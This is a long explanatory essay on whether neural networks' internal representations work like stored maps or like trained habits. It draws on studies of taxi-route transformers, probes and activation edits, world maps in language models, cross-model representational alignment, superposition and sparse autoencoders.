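# Do the internal representations of neural networks work like stored pictures or like habits?

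## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic training procedure, and only a little on rules written by a programmer. Researchers often write that a network "represents" a board position, a city or a lie, and they can mean two different things. On the picture account, the network contains something that resembles the thing or stands in for it, roughly as a street map stands in for a town. On the habit account, training has given the network a reliable way of responding to the thing, roughly as someone who has driven the same streets for twenty years turns at the right corner without consulting anything.

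### Directions through Manhattan

A neural network trained on driving directions fits both descriptions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe two ways to build a navigation tool. An engineer can survey every street and intersection and run a search over the result, or collect turn-by-turn directions from many trips and train a program to continue such sequences. The researchers tried the second method on Manhattan. They used the city's taxi records to generate routes over 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a string of compass moves. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in each string, using training data that contained no map.

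For pairs of origin and destination outside the training set, between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Accuracy this high is possible if that network had learned the street plan and used it to choose turns, but also if it had just become very good at continuing directions.

Vafa and colleagues then ran tests that seemed to favour the second. They replaced about one in ten of the shortest-path network's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, and the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. They also drew the street map implied by the routes of another network, trained on random walks through the city. The map included flyovers that don't exist in Manhattan and streets with impossible orientations.

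Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk network and reported that, on the contrary, it holds an accurate map, and its wrong turns come mostly from errors about the taxi's position on that map. Their repair only partly supports this. When they kept reinforcing the internal signal for the taxi's true position, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3% in one test, but success under detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. To understand what "holds a map" means here, we need to know what can be examined inside a network.

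### Weights, activations and training

The elementary step in a network is a weighted sum. A unit takes input numbers x₁ to xₙ and computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where f is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative results with zero. The numbers w and b are weights. The result a is an activation. Units sit in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. The random-walk taxi network has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. For every item in the route so far it computes a list of 1,600 activations, which each layer reads and adds to, and a mechanism called attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions. A final step converts the last list into a probability for every possible next move.

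Before training the weights are random, and so are the directions. The training procedure feeds in a route and compares the network's probabilities with the move that really came next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual move. With p = 0.2 the error is about 1.61; with p = 0.9 it is about 0.11. Calculus then yields, for each weight separately, how the error E would change if that weight changed slightly, and the procedure moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

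w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w,

with η a small number that sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch of routes. The random-walk network learned from 91 million of them. At no point does the procedure receive a definition of an intersection or a street. Any internal order that appears does so because it made the next move easier to predict.

A network's weights stay fixed after training and can be kept on disk for years. Its activations exist only while it processes a particular route, and the next route produces new ones. The phrase "stored picture" is therefore awkward, because the items researchers compare with a map are usually patterns of activation, which the network doesn't store. The weights do persist, but they are a standing tendency to turn inputs into outputs, which is closer to what people ordinarily call a habit.

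The taxi network combines the two. Beckmann and colleagues can read the taxi's current position from the activations. To test whether the network also encodes where each street leads, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, fed in a legal move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, it was the correct next intersection. The position is therefore a momentary state, while the street, at least in this test, appears as a tendency to pass from one state to another. Defenders of the two accounts can interpret this same measurement differently. A defender of the picture account can say that the map is the whole system of possible positions and transitions, while a defender of the habit account can point out that such a transition is a disposition to respond.

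### Vehicle, content, and ways of finding them

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it is about. In the taxi network, a vehicle might be one direction in the space of 1,600 activations, and its content might be that the taxi is at a certain corner. A vehicle need not share the properties of its content, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the insides of networks often blur the distinction, because they use "feature" both for a component of the network and for the property in the world that the component tracks. With the distinction in place, we can ask separately what a network represents and which of its states represent it.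 A harder question is what makes a given state about cats and not about cat-shaped things.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Beckmann and colleagues built one of the simplest kinds. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations that occurred when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave a characteristic direction u_v. They classified each new state by finding the intersection whose average was nearest. At layer 18, this method was correct 99.7% of the time on routes not used in the fitting.

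A probe shows that the information is there. To learn whether the network does anything with it, researchers use an intervention: they change an internal state during the computation and watch the output. Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but requiring different moves to reach it. They let the taxi arrive at X and then edited the activations h at layer 11:

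h ← h + 1.5·u_T − 1.5·u_X.

If the network's next move depends on this pattern, it should now make the correct move from T, even though the taxi's actual route led to X. It did so in 93% of 200 such scenes. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the patterns of random intersections were swapped in.

Using the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the shortest-path network's activations, against 99.6% from the random-walk network's. Vafa and colleagues had reported a probe that was right on 91% of examples for the shortest-path network, but that figure counts moments along routes, so it presumably gives busy intersections more weight, while the later one counts each intersection once. The two networks differ in size as well as in training data, so the gap between them may not be due to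 training data alone. Still, both give valid directions nearly all the time under ordinary conditions, and only the random-walk network seems to have much of a map.

An intervention works because something later in the system, which philosophers call the consumer, depends on the state. In the taxi network, the consumers of the position signal are the later layers that raise the scores of legal moves and lower those of illegal ones. A probe also depends on the state, but the researcher added it, so a successful probe doesn't show whether the network itself has any consumer for the information.

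### Information, usable information, used information

Much of the disagreement about whether networks have representations comes from people applying stricter or looser standards for what counts as one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing uses of the term into three levels. It starts from the neutral term "internal state", which means a measured pattern that may or may not be a representation.

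At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on. By this standard, heart rate represents excitement, and every layer of the taxi network represents the route so far. Computer scientists often use "represent" in this sense, which lets them study the mathematics of activations without entering a philosophical dispute. But it puts few limits on what a state can represent. Baker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it plausibly represents all three. Level 1 also provides no principle for deciding when a state misrepresents something.

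At Level 2, the information must also be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later processing could use, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form so tangled that a simple decoder could not extract it until several later stages of the visual system had untangled it. The standard Level 2 test is a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums. The result depends on the researcher's assumptions about the system's task and what its later stages could decode, and a state can pass the test without having any effect on the rest of the system.

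At Level 3, the system uses the state. Baker and colleagues give the example of a monkey brain area that responds to the direction of moving dots. When experimenters alter its activity, the monkey's judgement of the direction changes. The teleportation edit is the same kind of evidence for the taxi network. But showing that a state affects behaviour does not settle what the state is about. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its strike at prey, and they still dispute whether the state there is about food or about small moving objects.

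Baker and colleagues insist that the levels suit different research projects and are not a ranking. In an informal poll they ran at a 2024 conference, some participants said they think about representation at a higher level than their publications support, and none reported the reverse.

The picture account has to satisfy Levels 2 and 3 together. It needs internal states whose relations to one another preserve the relations among the things represented, and it needs consumers that use this format. A map that only the experimenter can read would not qualify. The habit account sits at Level 3, and format matters much less to it as long as a state reliably leads to the right response. The levels may not cover every habit, because they grade internal states, and a habit may lie in how the weights carry the network from any state to the next, without any single state that stands for it.

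### Both accounts at full strength

On the picture account, there is a structural correspondence between the network's internal states and Manhattan's intersections, meaning that the relations among the states mirror the relations among the intersections, and the network's success depends on this match. This doesn't require a small image of Manhattan inside the network. The states may be spread over hundreds of numbers, may be inexact, and may last only as long as the computation. Beckmann and colleagues found that a linear formula fitted on 80% of the intersections predicts the latitude and longitude of the rest from their patterns, accounting for about 99% of the variation. They take this kind of result, together with the edit, to meet the two conditions that philosophers have proposed, correspondence and exploitation. The view is attractive because it lets one body of information serve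 many purposes, including some that never came up in training. It also makes it possible to say where a mistake occurs, since the map can be right while the system that finds its place on the map goes wrong.

The everyday meaning of "habit" makes the habit account easy to misunderstand. In the pragmatist tradition, a habit is a general disposition that ties a cue to an act and to an expectation of what will follow, and a failed expectation prompts a change in the habit. Legg's *Discursive Habits* builds on the work of Charles Peirce, who founded that tradition. It keeps the word "representation" but rejects the idea that theorists must find a copy of the world inside the organism. John Dewey, a later pragmatist, distinguished habit from repetition. In *Education as Growth*, he allowed that a fixed habit can be a rut, but said it can equally be a power so well established that its owner always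 has it available. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he argued that habits keep working when no one sees them work. His example is a person who can walk, who sees distances differently even while sitting still. A habit in this sense is flexible, shapes perception as well as action, and applies in situations quite unlike those in which it formed.

Applied to a network, the habit account says that the competence is a trained disposition to continue routes. The patterns a probe detects are stages in carrying out that disposition. They represent intersections because of how the network then uses them and because training corrected what it did. If they are also laid out like the city, that needs explaining, but it isn't what makes them representations.

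The habit account risks being trivial, since one can describe any competent behaviour as a disposition to behave competently. The picture account has a similar problem, because an ingenious enough researcher can find some mapping between almost any two collections of things. Both accounts therefore need predictions that could turn out to be false.

Pictures and habits would make different internal states similar. If the network works from a picture, intersections that are close together in the city should have similar patterns, and if it works from habits, intersections that call for the same response should have similar patterns, wherever they are. Beckmann and colleagues found both tendencies, and the second was stronger. When they grouped intersections by the taxi's legal moves, 91% had patterns closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. In a smaller network that they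 followed through training, the patterns encoded the legal moves before they reliably distinguished one intersection from another.

The accounts also imply different patterns of failure. A habit should weaken as circumstances move away from those in which it formed, while a map of the whole city should work as well for an unusual journey as for a common one, as long as the network can still locate itself. In the random-walk network, the position signal drops sharply once the taxi has made 60 or more moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. This situation makes up 0.1% of states under training conditions and 5.4% in the test that produced the bad map. The drop is consistent with a habit failing in unfamiliar circumstances. Beckmann and colleagues instead think the network has trouble locating itself on an intact map. Performance improved after they strengthened the signal, which is evidence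 for their reading, though more than a quarter of the journeys in the detour test still failed.

Correcting the network should distinguish the two accounts more clearly. Suppose the city closes a street, and engineers briefly retrain the network on a few dozen routes that used to run along it. If the network uses a single map for every journey, the closure should change all the routes that would have used that street, including those from origins absent from the retraining. If it has a family of habits, the change should spread only to situations the network treats as calling for the same response, and a taxi that reaches the corner from an unfamiliar side may still turn into the closed street.

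## Representation as resemblance between structures

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the picture account its best-known form in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In a notebook from 1914 he mentions a Paris court that reconstructed a motor accident with dolls. Each doll stood for a person, and its position showed where that person had been. In the *Tractatus* he extended this idea to every meaningful sentence. The elements of a picture stand for objects, and their arrangement shows a possible arrangement of those objects. The picture is true if the objects are arranged that way and false if they aren't. It shows the same possible situation either way, so the theory allows for error.

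The likeness need not be visible. In Wittgenstein's example, the score of a piece of music, the groove of a gramophone record and the sound waves look nothing alike, but rules lead from each to the others. The theory can therefore apply to a neural network, whose activations are only lists of numbers. Most objections to the picture account start from the fact that nobody decides what a network's activations stand for, whereas in the courtroom somebody decides which doll stands for which driver.

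### A map of four towns

Suppose a network has a set of internal states V, and a relation R holds between some pairs of them. Outside the network there is a set of things T, with a relation S between some pairs. A mapping f, which assigns a thing to each state, preserves the structure if, for any two states v₁ and v₂,

R(v₁, v₂) if and only if S(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

A structure-preserving mapping of this kind is a homomorphism. If it also pairs each state with exactly one thing and each thing with exactly one state, it is an isomorphism. The philosopher Fintan Mallory used to define this sort of representation by a version of isomorphism. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, he accepts Corey Maley's argument for requiring only a homomorphism, since there is no reason to forbid several states from standing for the same thing. This is normal in neural networks. The taxi network,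 for example, passes through many slightly different activations at the same street corner.

Suppose four towns, Ashby, Brook, Carr and Dale, lie in that order along one road. S holds between two towns if they are next to each other, so it holds for Ashby and Brook, Brook and Carr, and Carr and Dale. Suppose also that a network has four states, numbered 1 to 4, and that R holds between two states if their activations are similar. State 1 is similar to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4, and no other pair is similar. Then the mapping that sends 1 to Ashby, 2 to Brook, 3 to Carr and 4 to Dale preserves the structure, because similarity between states matches adjacency between towns, as lines do on a paper map.

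### Twenty-four ways to label the states

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four states to the four towns one to one. With R fixed in advance as similarity of activation, only two of them preserve the structure, the one just given and its mirror image, which starts with 1 at Dale. Assigning 1 to Ashby, 2 to Carr, 3 to Brook and 4 to Dale fails, for example, because states 1 and 2 are similar but Ashby and Carr are not neighbours. A correspondence is therefore informative here, since a random assignment would have only a 1 in 12 chance of producing it. If the stretches of road were 5, 10 and 20 kilometres long, and the differences between activations had to grow in step with them, the mirror image would fail too.

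The researcher can make any of the 24 assignments preserve the roads by choosing R freely. For the assignment that just failed, the researcher can define a new relation R′ that holds between states 1 and 3, 3 and 2, and 2 and 4. The assignment preserves the roads perfectly under R′, because R′ is the road network copied back onto the states. This method depends only on there being four states, so it would work equally well with four pebbles.

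The mathematician Max Newman published this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things can have any given structure, if we are free to choose the relations between them. Saying only that the world has a certain structure therefore tells us little more than how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

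A researcher studying a network has a lot of this freedom, since there are dozens of layers to choose from and many ways to measure similarity. Testing on new cases helps rule out accidental matches. A relation made up to fit four towns would fit a fifth only by chance, so if a mapping fitted on some cities predicts the positions of others, the match is not an accident of the fitting. But the match could still be irrelevant to anything the network does.

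### Correspondences that the system uses

The usual reply to Newman's objection, which Nicholas Shea developed in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it. A standard example is navigation in rats. Each of a rat's place cells fires most when the rat is at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations have strong excitatory connections. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain can activate this network while the rat stays still. Cells that fire together stand for locations that are close together, and the brain uses this correspondence to find the shortest route to a goal.

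Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the reply to language models and divides it into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relation between the vehicles. Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour. Someone might find a mapping under which the shades preserve some relation in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The same condition rules out R′, unless some later stage of the network happens to respond to it.

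Success relevance, the other condition, requires that the system does its task well because the correspondence holds. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might respond to the distances between its own states, but their match with the asteroids would not help explain how frogs catch flies.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the causal sensitivity condition. Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector (a list of numbers) to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Where it worked, unlike the colour of neurons, the offset between a country's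 activations and its capital's seems to have affected the output.

Success relevance is harder to establish, because it is unclear what counts as success for a system that only reads and writes text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated this with an octopus that taps into a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the two speakers. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it is hard to see how any of its internal states could be about coconuts. If its only task is to send plausible signals, a correspondence between its internal states and the signals would seem to explain its success completely.

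Williams answers that the task depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. "Warsaw" is now a false answer to the question about the capital, but it is still the most probable next word, so it is still a successful answer for a model trained only to predict text. Most chatbots are trained further, with people rating answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Williams thinks the truth of the answers then helped to shape the model's dispositions, so "Warsaw" counts as a failure. This seems a bit too quick, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and in this example most of them still believe that Warsaw is the capital. So the ratings tie the model's task to the facts only as far as the raters know them.

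Even a model trained only on prediction might use a correspondence with the world to make its predictions. To continue a text by someone with a poor grasp of geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes, or it might rely on word associations throughout. Williams proposes an experiment to test which it does. Australia probably occurs more often with Sydney than with its capital, and Nigeria more often with Lagos, so the most common pairs differ from the true ones. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the true capitals more closely, and separately to match the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves performance more. The measure of performance would have to suit the training, so a purely predictive model would be judged on the probability of the next word and a model trained on ratings on truth.

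### A world map inside a language model

The most famous evidence for picture-like structure in language models concerns geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through the Llama-2 models. They recorded the activations at the last word or word fragment of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from them. They did the same with the names of 37,539 historical figures to predict the year each one died.

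They scored the probes on names left out of the fitting, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation around the mean).

A perfect prediction gets 1, a constant guess at the average gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative score. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better. So the information lies along fairly straight directions in activation space, roughly as one would hope for a map with two axes.

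Gurnee and Tegmark noted that this could be misleading. Suppose the model has one internal direction for "is in France", another for "is in Japan", and so on, with no geometry relating them. A probe could weight each direction by the country's latitude and place every town at the centre of the right country. The geography would then be in the probe, and the model would represent only which country each town is in. To test this, they left out whole countries when fitting the probes. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the centre but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours.

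Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, pursued the worry by fitting the same kind of probe to static word vectors, to vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, and to the activations of two language models. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. A program looks up the numbers for a name without running a network. The table gives results for 5,984 places left out of the fitting. The third column is the correlation between predicted and true latitude among places in the same country.

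| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| Static Wikipedia entry vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

The entry vectors have an advantage because they are already matched to the right place, while a language model must identify the place from its name. Even so, they show how much apparent geography can come from word associations. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country gives an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the rows above. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, all of these probes did worse than guessing that continent's average position.

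That last failure does not rule out a map. If the model's coordinates are curved relative to latitude and longitude, a linear probe may fail to extend to Africa even though the model places Africa sensibly. Another of Barenholtz's results supports the map. After he removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country label, a fresh probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This would not be possible if the model had only a list of countries, but the headline R² still mostly measures how well the model sorts places into countries.

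Why should word associations contain a map at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that words for nearby places and times tend to occur together. They assume that the probability of finding words i and j together is

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j),

where the function C depends only on how far apart the two things are. They then prove that word vectors learned from such statistics have coordinates that rise and fall like waves. For the twelve months, the two largest coordinates of month m are proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which puts the months on a circle. With years, a linear probe can recover the date from the waves, and it gets more precise as it reads more of them. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in simple word vectors and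 in large language models. The circle of months survived even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months together, because the season also affects how often many other words occur.

This supports one of the rival explanations that Williams describes. The activations may match the world only because they match the statistics of language, which in turn match the world. A defender of the picture account can reply that this is no coincidence, since people mention neighbouring towns together because the towns are neighbours. That is true, but the model's success at predicting text might depend only on the match between its activations and the statistics of language.

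Changing the map can change the model's answers. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activation tracked release dates. When they held it at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested places in a smaller model, GPT-Neo, using prompts made of a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". The experiment shifted the city's activations step by step, so that the position a probe decoded from them moved closer to the true one or further from it. Shifts away from the true position reduced the accuracy of the answers to nearly zero, while shifts towards it improved accuracy by 0.18 percentage points.

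Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already about as good as it could be. Another possibility is that eighty steps away from the true position push the activations into a range that later layers can't process. In a related test, where a separate classifier named the country, random changes did no harm, but Chen and colleagues give no such comparison for the model's own next word. In the classifier test they also shifted the activations for Tokyo towards the position of Buenos Aires. This raised the scores of Argentina and Brazil and lowered those of Japan and China, but not by enough to change the answer. The similar edit to the taxi network usually did change the move. As Williams notes, Chen and colleagues also judged answers by the facts, although the model had been trained only to predict, and they never altered the rival correspondence with word statistics.

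Newer work on spatial reasoning has also produced mixed results. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), linear probes recovered the spatial quantities that a task required with an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Copying activations from one run of a model into another shifted its answers towards the layout in the copied run. But the spatial information was short-lived, differed from task to task and only weakly influenced the model's decisions.

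### When networks agree with one another

If many networks with different designs and training data ended up with the same internal structure, that structure would be hard to attribute to a researcher's free choice of relations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network handles only images and the other only text. They suggested that this happens because the representations all approximate the single reality that the images and texts come from, hence the reference to Plato.

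The activations of two networks usually differ in length and have no axes in common, so nobody can compare them number by number. Kernel alignment compares only relations. Take a set of photographs with captions, and run the photographs through a vision network f and the captions through a language network g. For each network, compute how similar its activations are for every pair of items, for instance by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The resulting table of similarities is the kernel, K_f for one network and K_g for the other. Next, centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. Finally, measure how well the two tables match:

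alignment = Σ K_f(i, j) · K_g(i, j) / √( Σ K_f(i, j)² · Σ K_g(i, j)² ),

where the sums run over all pairs of items i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. It is high if, say, the vision network treats a photograph of a wolf much like one of a dog and unlike one of a teapot, and the language network does the same with the captions. This version is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. A more local measure looks up each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and records the share that appear on both lists.

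*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores of this kind can rise as networks get larger even if nothing else improves. One cause is width, the length of the list of activations. If that list is long compared with the number of items, two random lists tend to be almost unrelated, so every item resembles itself and hardly anything else. The kernels of two networks with nothing in common then look alike, since each is large on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 30 layers each allow 900, so the best match tends to be higher for the deeper pair even when all the matches are due to chance.

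Their correction is to find out what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the captions, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong one, and compute the score again, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. With an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, only 0.14 remains.

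Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions and following Huh and colleagues' procedure. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they found no systematic growth in CKA with model size. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore match the vision models more closely on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues' *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders the measures from weak to strong agreement. The Platonic claim belongs at the strong end, but the evidence for it, overlap of neighbours, is near the weak end.

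This narrows the picture account without refuting it. Being a neighbour is still a relation, and a diagram that gets neighbours right but distances wrong can be very useful, as underground maps are. The larger difficulty is that the comparison is between networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment can't establish what an internal state is about. If a state occurs for dogs and also for some horses in bad light, finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show whether the state means "dog" or "dog or dimly lit horse". They think the evidence supports only the claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, and they would rather ask what these structures do in particular tasks.

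Wittgenstein later described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence than agreement between those copies, because the models learn from different kinds of data. But photographs and captions both come from people, who choose what to photograph and what to write about. Two networks could agree because their data reflect the same world or because the data reflect the same human choices, and comparing their kernels doesn't show which.

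### Several vehicles in one network

We can ask whether the individual parts of a network picture anything, as well as whether the whole network does. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, looked for a match between individual parts of networks and individual aspects of what they model, and found no good reason to believe there is one. He compared networks to highly idealised scientific models, such as the grids of points that physicists once used to simulate flowing liquids. The grid reproduces the overall flow, but each point stands for a whole region of the liquid, and the edges between points correspond to nothing in the liquid. Researchers using probes have since found more detail in networks than this comparison suggests, though mostly in directions spread over many units rather than in single parts.

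Mallory argues that a language model probably has several kinds of vehicle and several formats, as a natural language has both names and sentences. Some vehicles are purely nominal. For example, before a model processes a text, a program replaces each word or fragment with a number from a list, and closeness between two numbers usually means nothing. A direction in activation space can instead have an analogue format, in which small steps along the direction go with small changes in what it represents, such as from one year to the next. This is useful because a little noise in the activations causes only a little error in the content.

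Mallory uses the term "structural representation" more strictly, only for cases where the network computes with the relations between its vehicles. He thinks a transformer's attention mechanism makes this possible. To decide how much the word at position i should take from the word at position j, the network turns the activations at the two positions into two new lists of numbers, q_i and k_j, and computes their dot product, q_i · k_j. The result depends on how the two lists are related, and the rest of the network uses it. Older recurrent networks, which compress everything read so far into a single list, have no comparable operation.

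On this classification, the world map in Llama-2 is analogue at best for now. The activations for Lyon and Marseille may well be closer together than those for Lyon and Osaka, and a probe can convert the difference into kilometres. To show that the map is also structural, researchers would have to find a computation in the model, perhaps in an attention layer, that takes the activations for two cities and produces a result that depends on how far apart the cities are.

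## Identified features as the representations

Most researchers who look inside language models search for single directions in activation space rather than maps. Each direction they look for stands for one property, such as being about dogs or being in Arabic, and they usually call these directions the model's representations. On this view, representations are more like words than pictures. Each direction has its content independently of its relations to the others, and a pattern of activation amounts to a list of the words that apply to the current input.

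### Properties as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a list of activations x is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M.

Each a is the direction for one property, and the number z in front of it measures how strongly the input has that property. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal heavily at Wimbledon. Being about tennis, mentioning each player and taking place in England would get positive numbers, and almost every other property would get zero. The vector that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" behaves like one of these directions, and so does the single unit that tracked release dates.

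If all the directions were perpendicular, a later layer could read each property without interference from the others. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model with a few thousand activations per layer has to represent far more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested that networks do this by using directions that overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as few properties are present at once.

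Three directions in a plane are enough to see why. Place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

A later unit can measure a property by taking the dot product of x with the property's arrow. If only property 1 is present, at strength 1, then x = a₁ and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero, as many networks already do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths of all three properties, recovered from the two numbers in x.

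If properties 1 and 2 are both present, x = a₁ + a₂ = (½, √3/2), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the cut-off, the readings pick out the right two properties, but at half strength. The correct strengths can still be recovered from x, since no other pair of positive strengths gives the same point, but a simple consumer gets them wrong. If property 1 is fully present and property 2 is present at only 0.4, the reading for property 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the cut-off removes it. If all three are equally present, the arrows cancel and x is the same as when none is present.

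Properties interfere with each other much less in larger spaces. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.025 for the 1,600 activations of the taxi network. Twenty other properties at full strength would change the reading of one property by only about 0.11.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes the individual units of a network hard to interpret, because each unit takes part in many overlapping directions and so responds to unrelated things. To work back from the activations to the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network whose only job is to rewrite the activations. Its encoder turns the n activations in x into a longer list f of m numbers:

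f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ is a simple function such as the one that replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity in f, with strength λ, so that only a few of its numbers are nonzero for any input. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. The columns together make up the dictionary, and one column with its number in f is an entry. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 entries for the language model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for every activation. A common variant called TopK has no penalty, and its encoder keeps only the k largest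 numbers in f.

Finally, researchers interpret each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can then score the description by checking whether it predicts which new texts will activate the entry.

The penalty on activity can favour dictionary entries for combinations of properties. In the example with three arrows, rebuilding a₁ + a₂ exactly from the separate entries for properties 1 and 2 takes two numbers equal to 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But a₁ + a₂ also has length 1, so a fourth entry pointing that way could rebuild the same point with a single 1, for a penalty of λ. Adding this entry lowers the loss if the two properties often occur together and the dictionary has room for it.

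*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries might contain each colour and each shape, while one with nine might contain the combinations, such as "blue square" and "red circle". The larger dictionary gives a sparser description of each object because it uses one entry instead of two, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

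### A weak claim and a strong one

Few researchers dispute that some properties have directions. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes this weak claim from the strong claim that nearly everything a network represents has its own direction. Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, thought that much of his field was relying on the strong claim without stating it. He found that the field's methods also assumed that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation.

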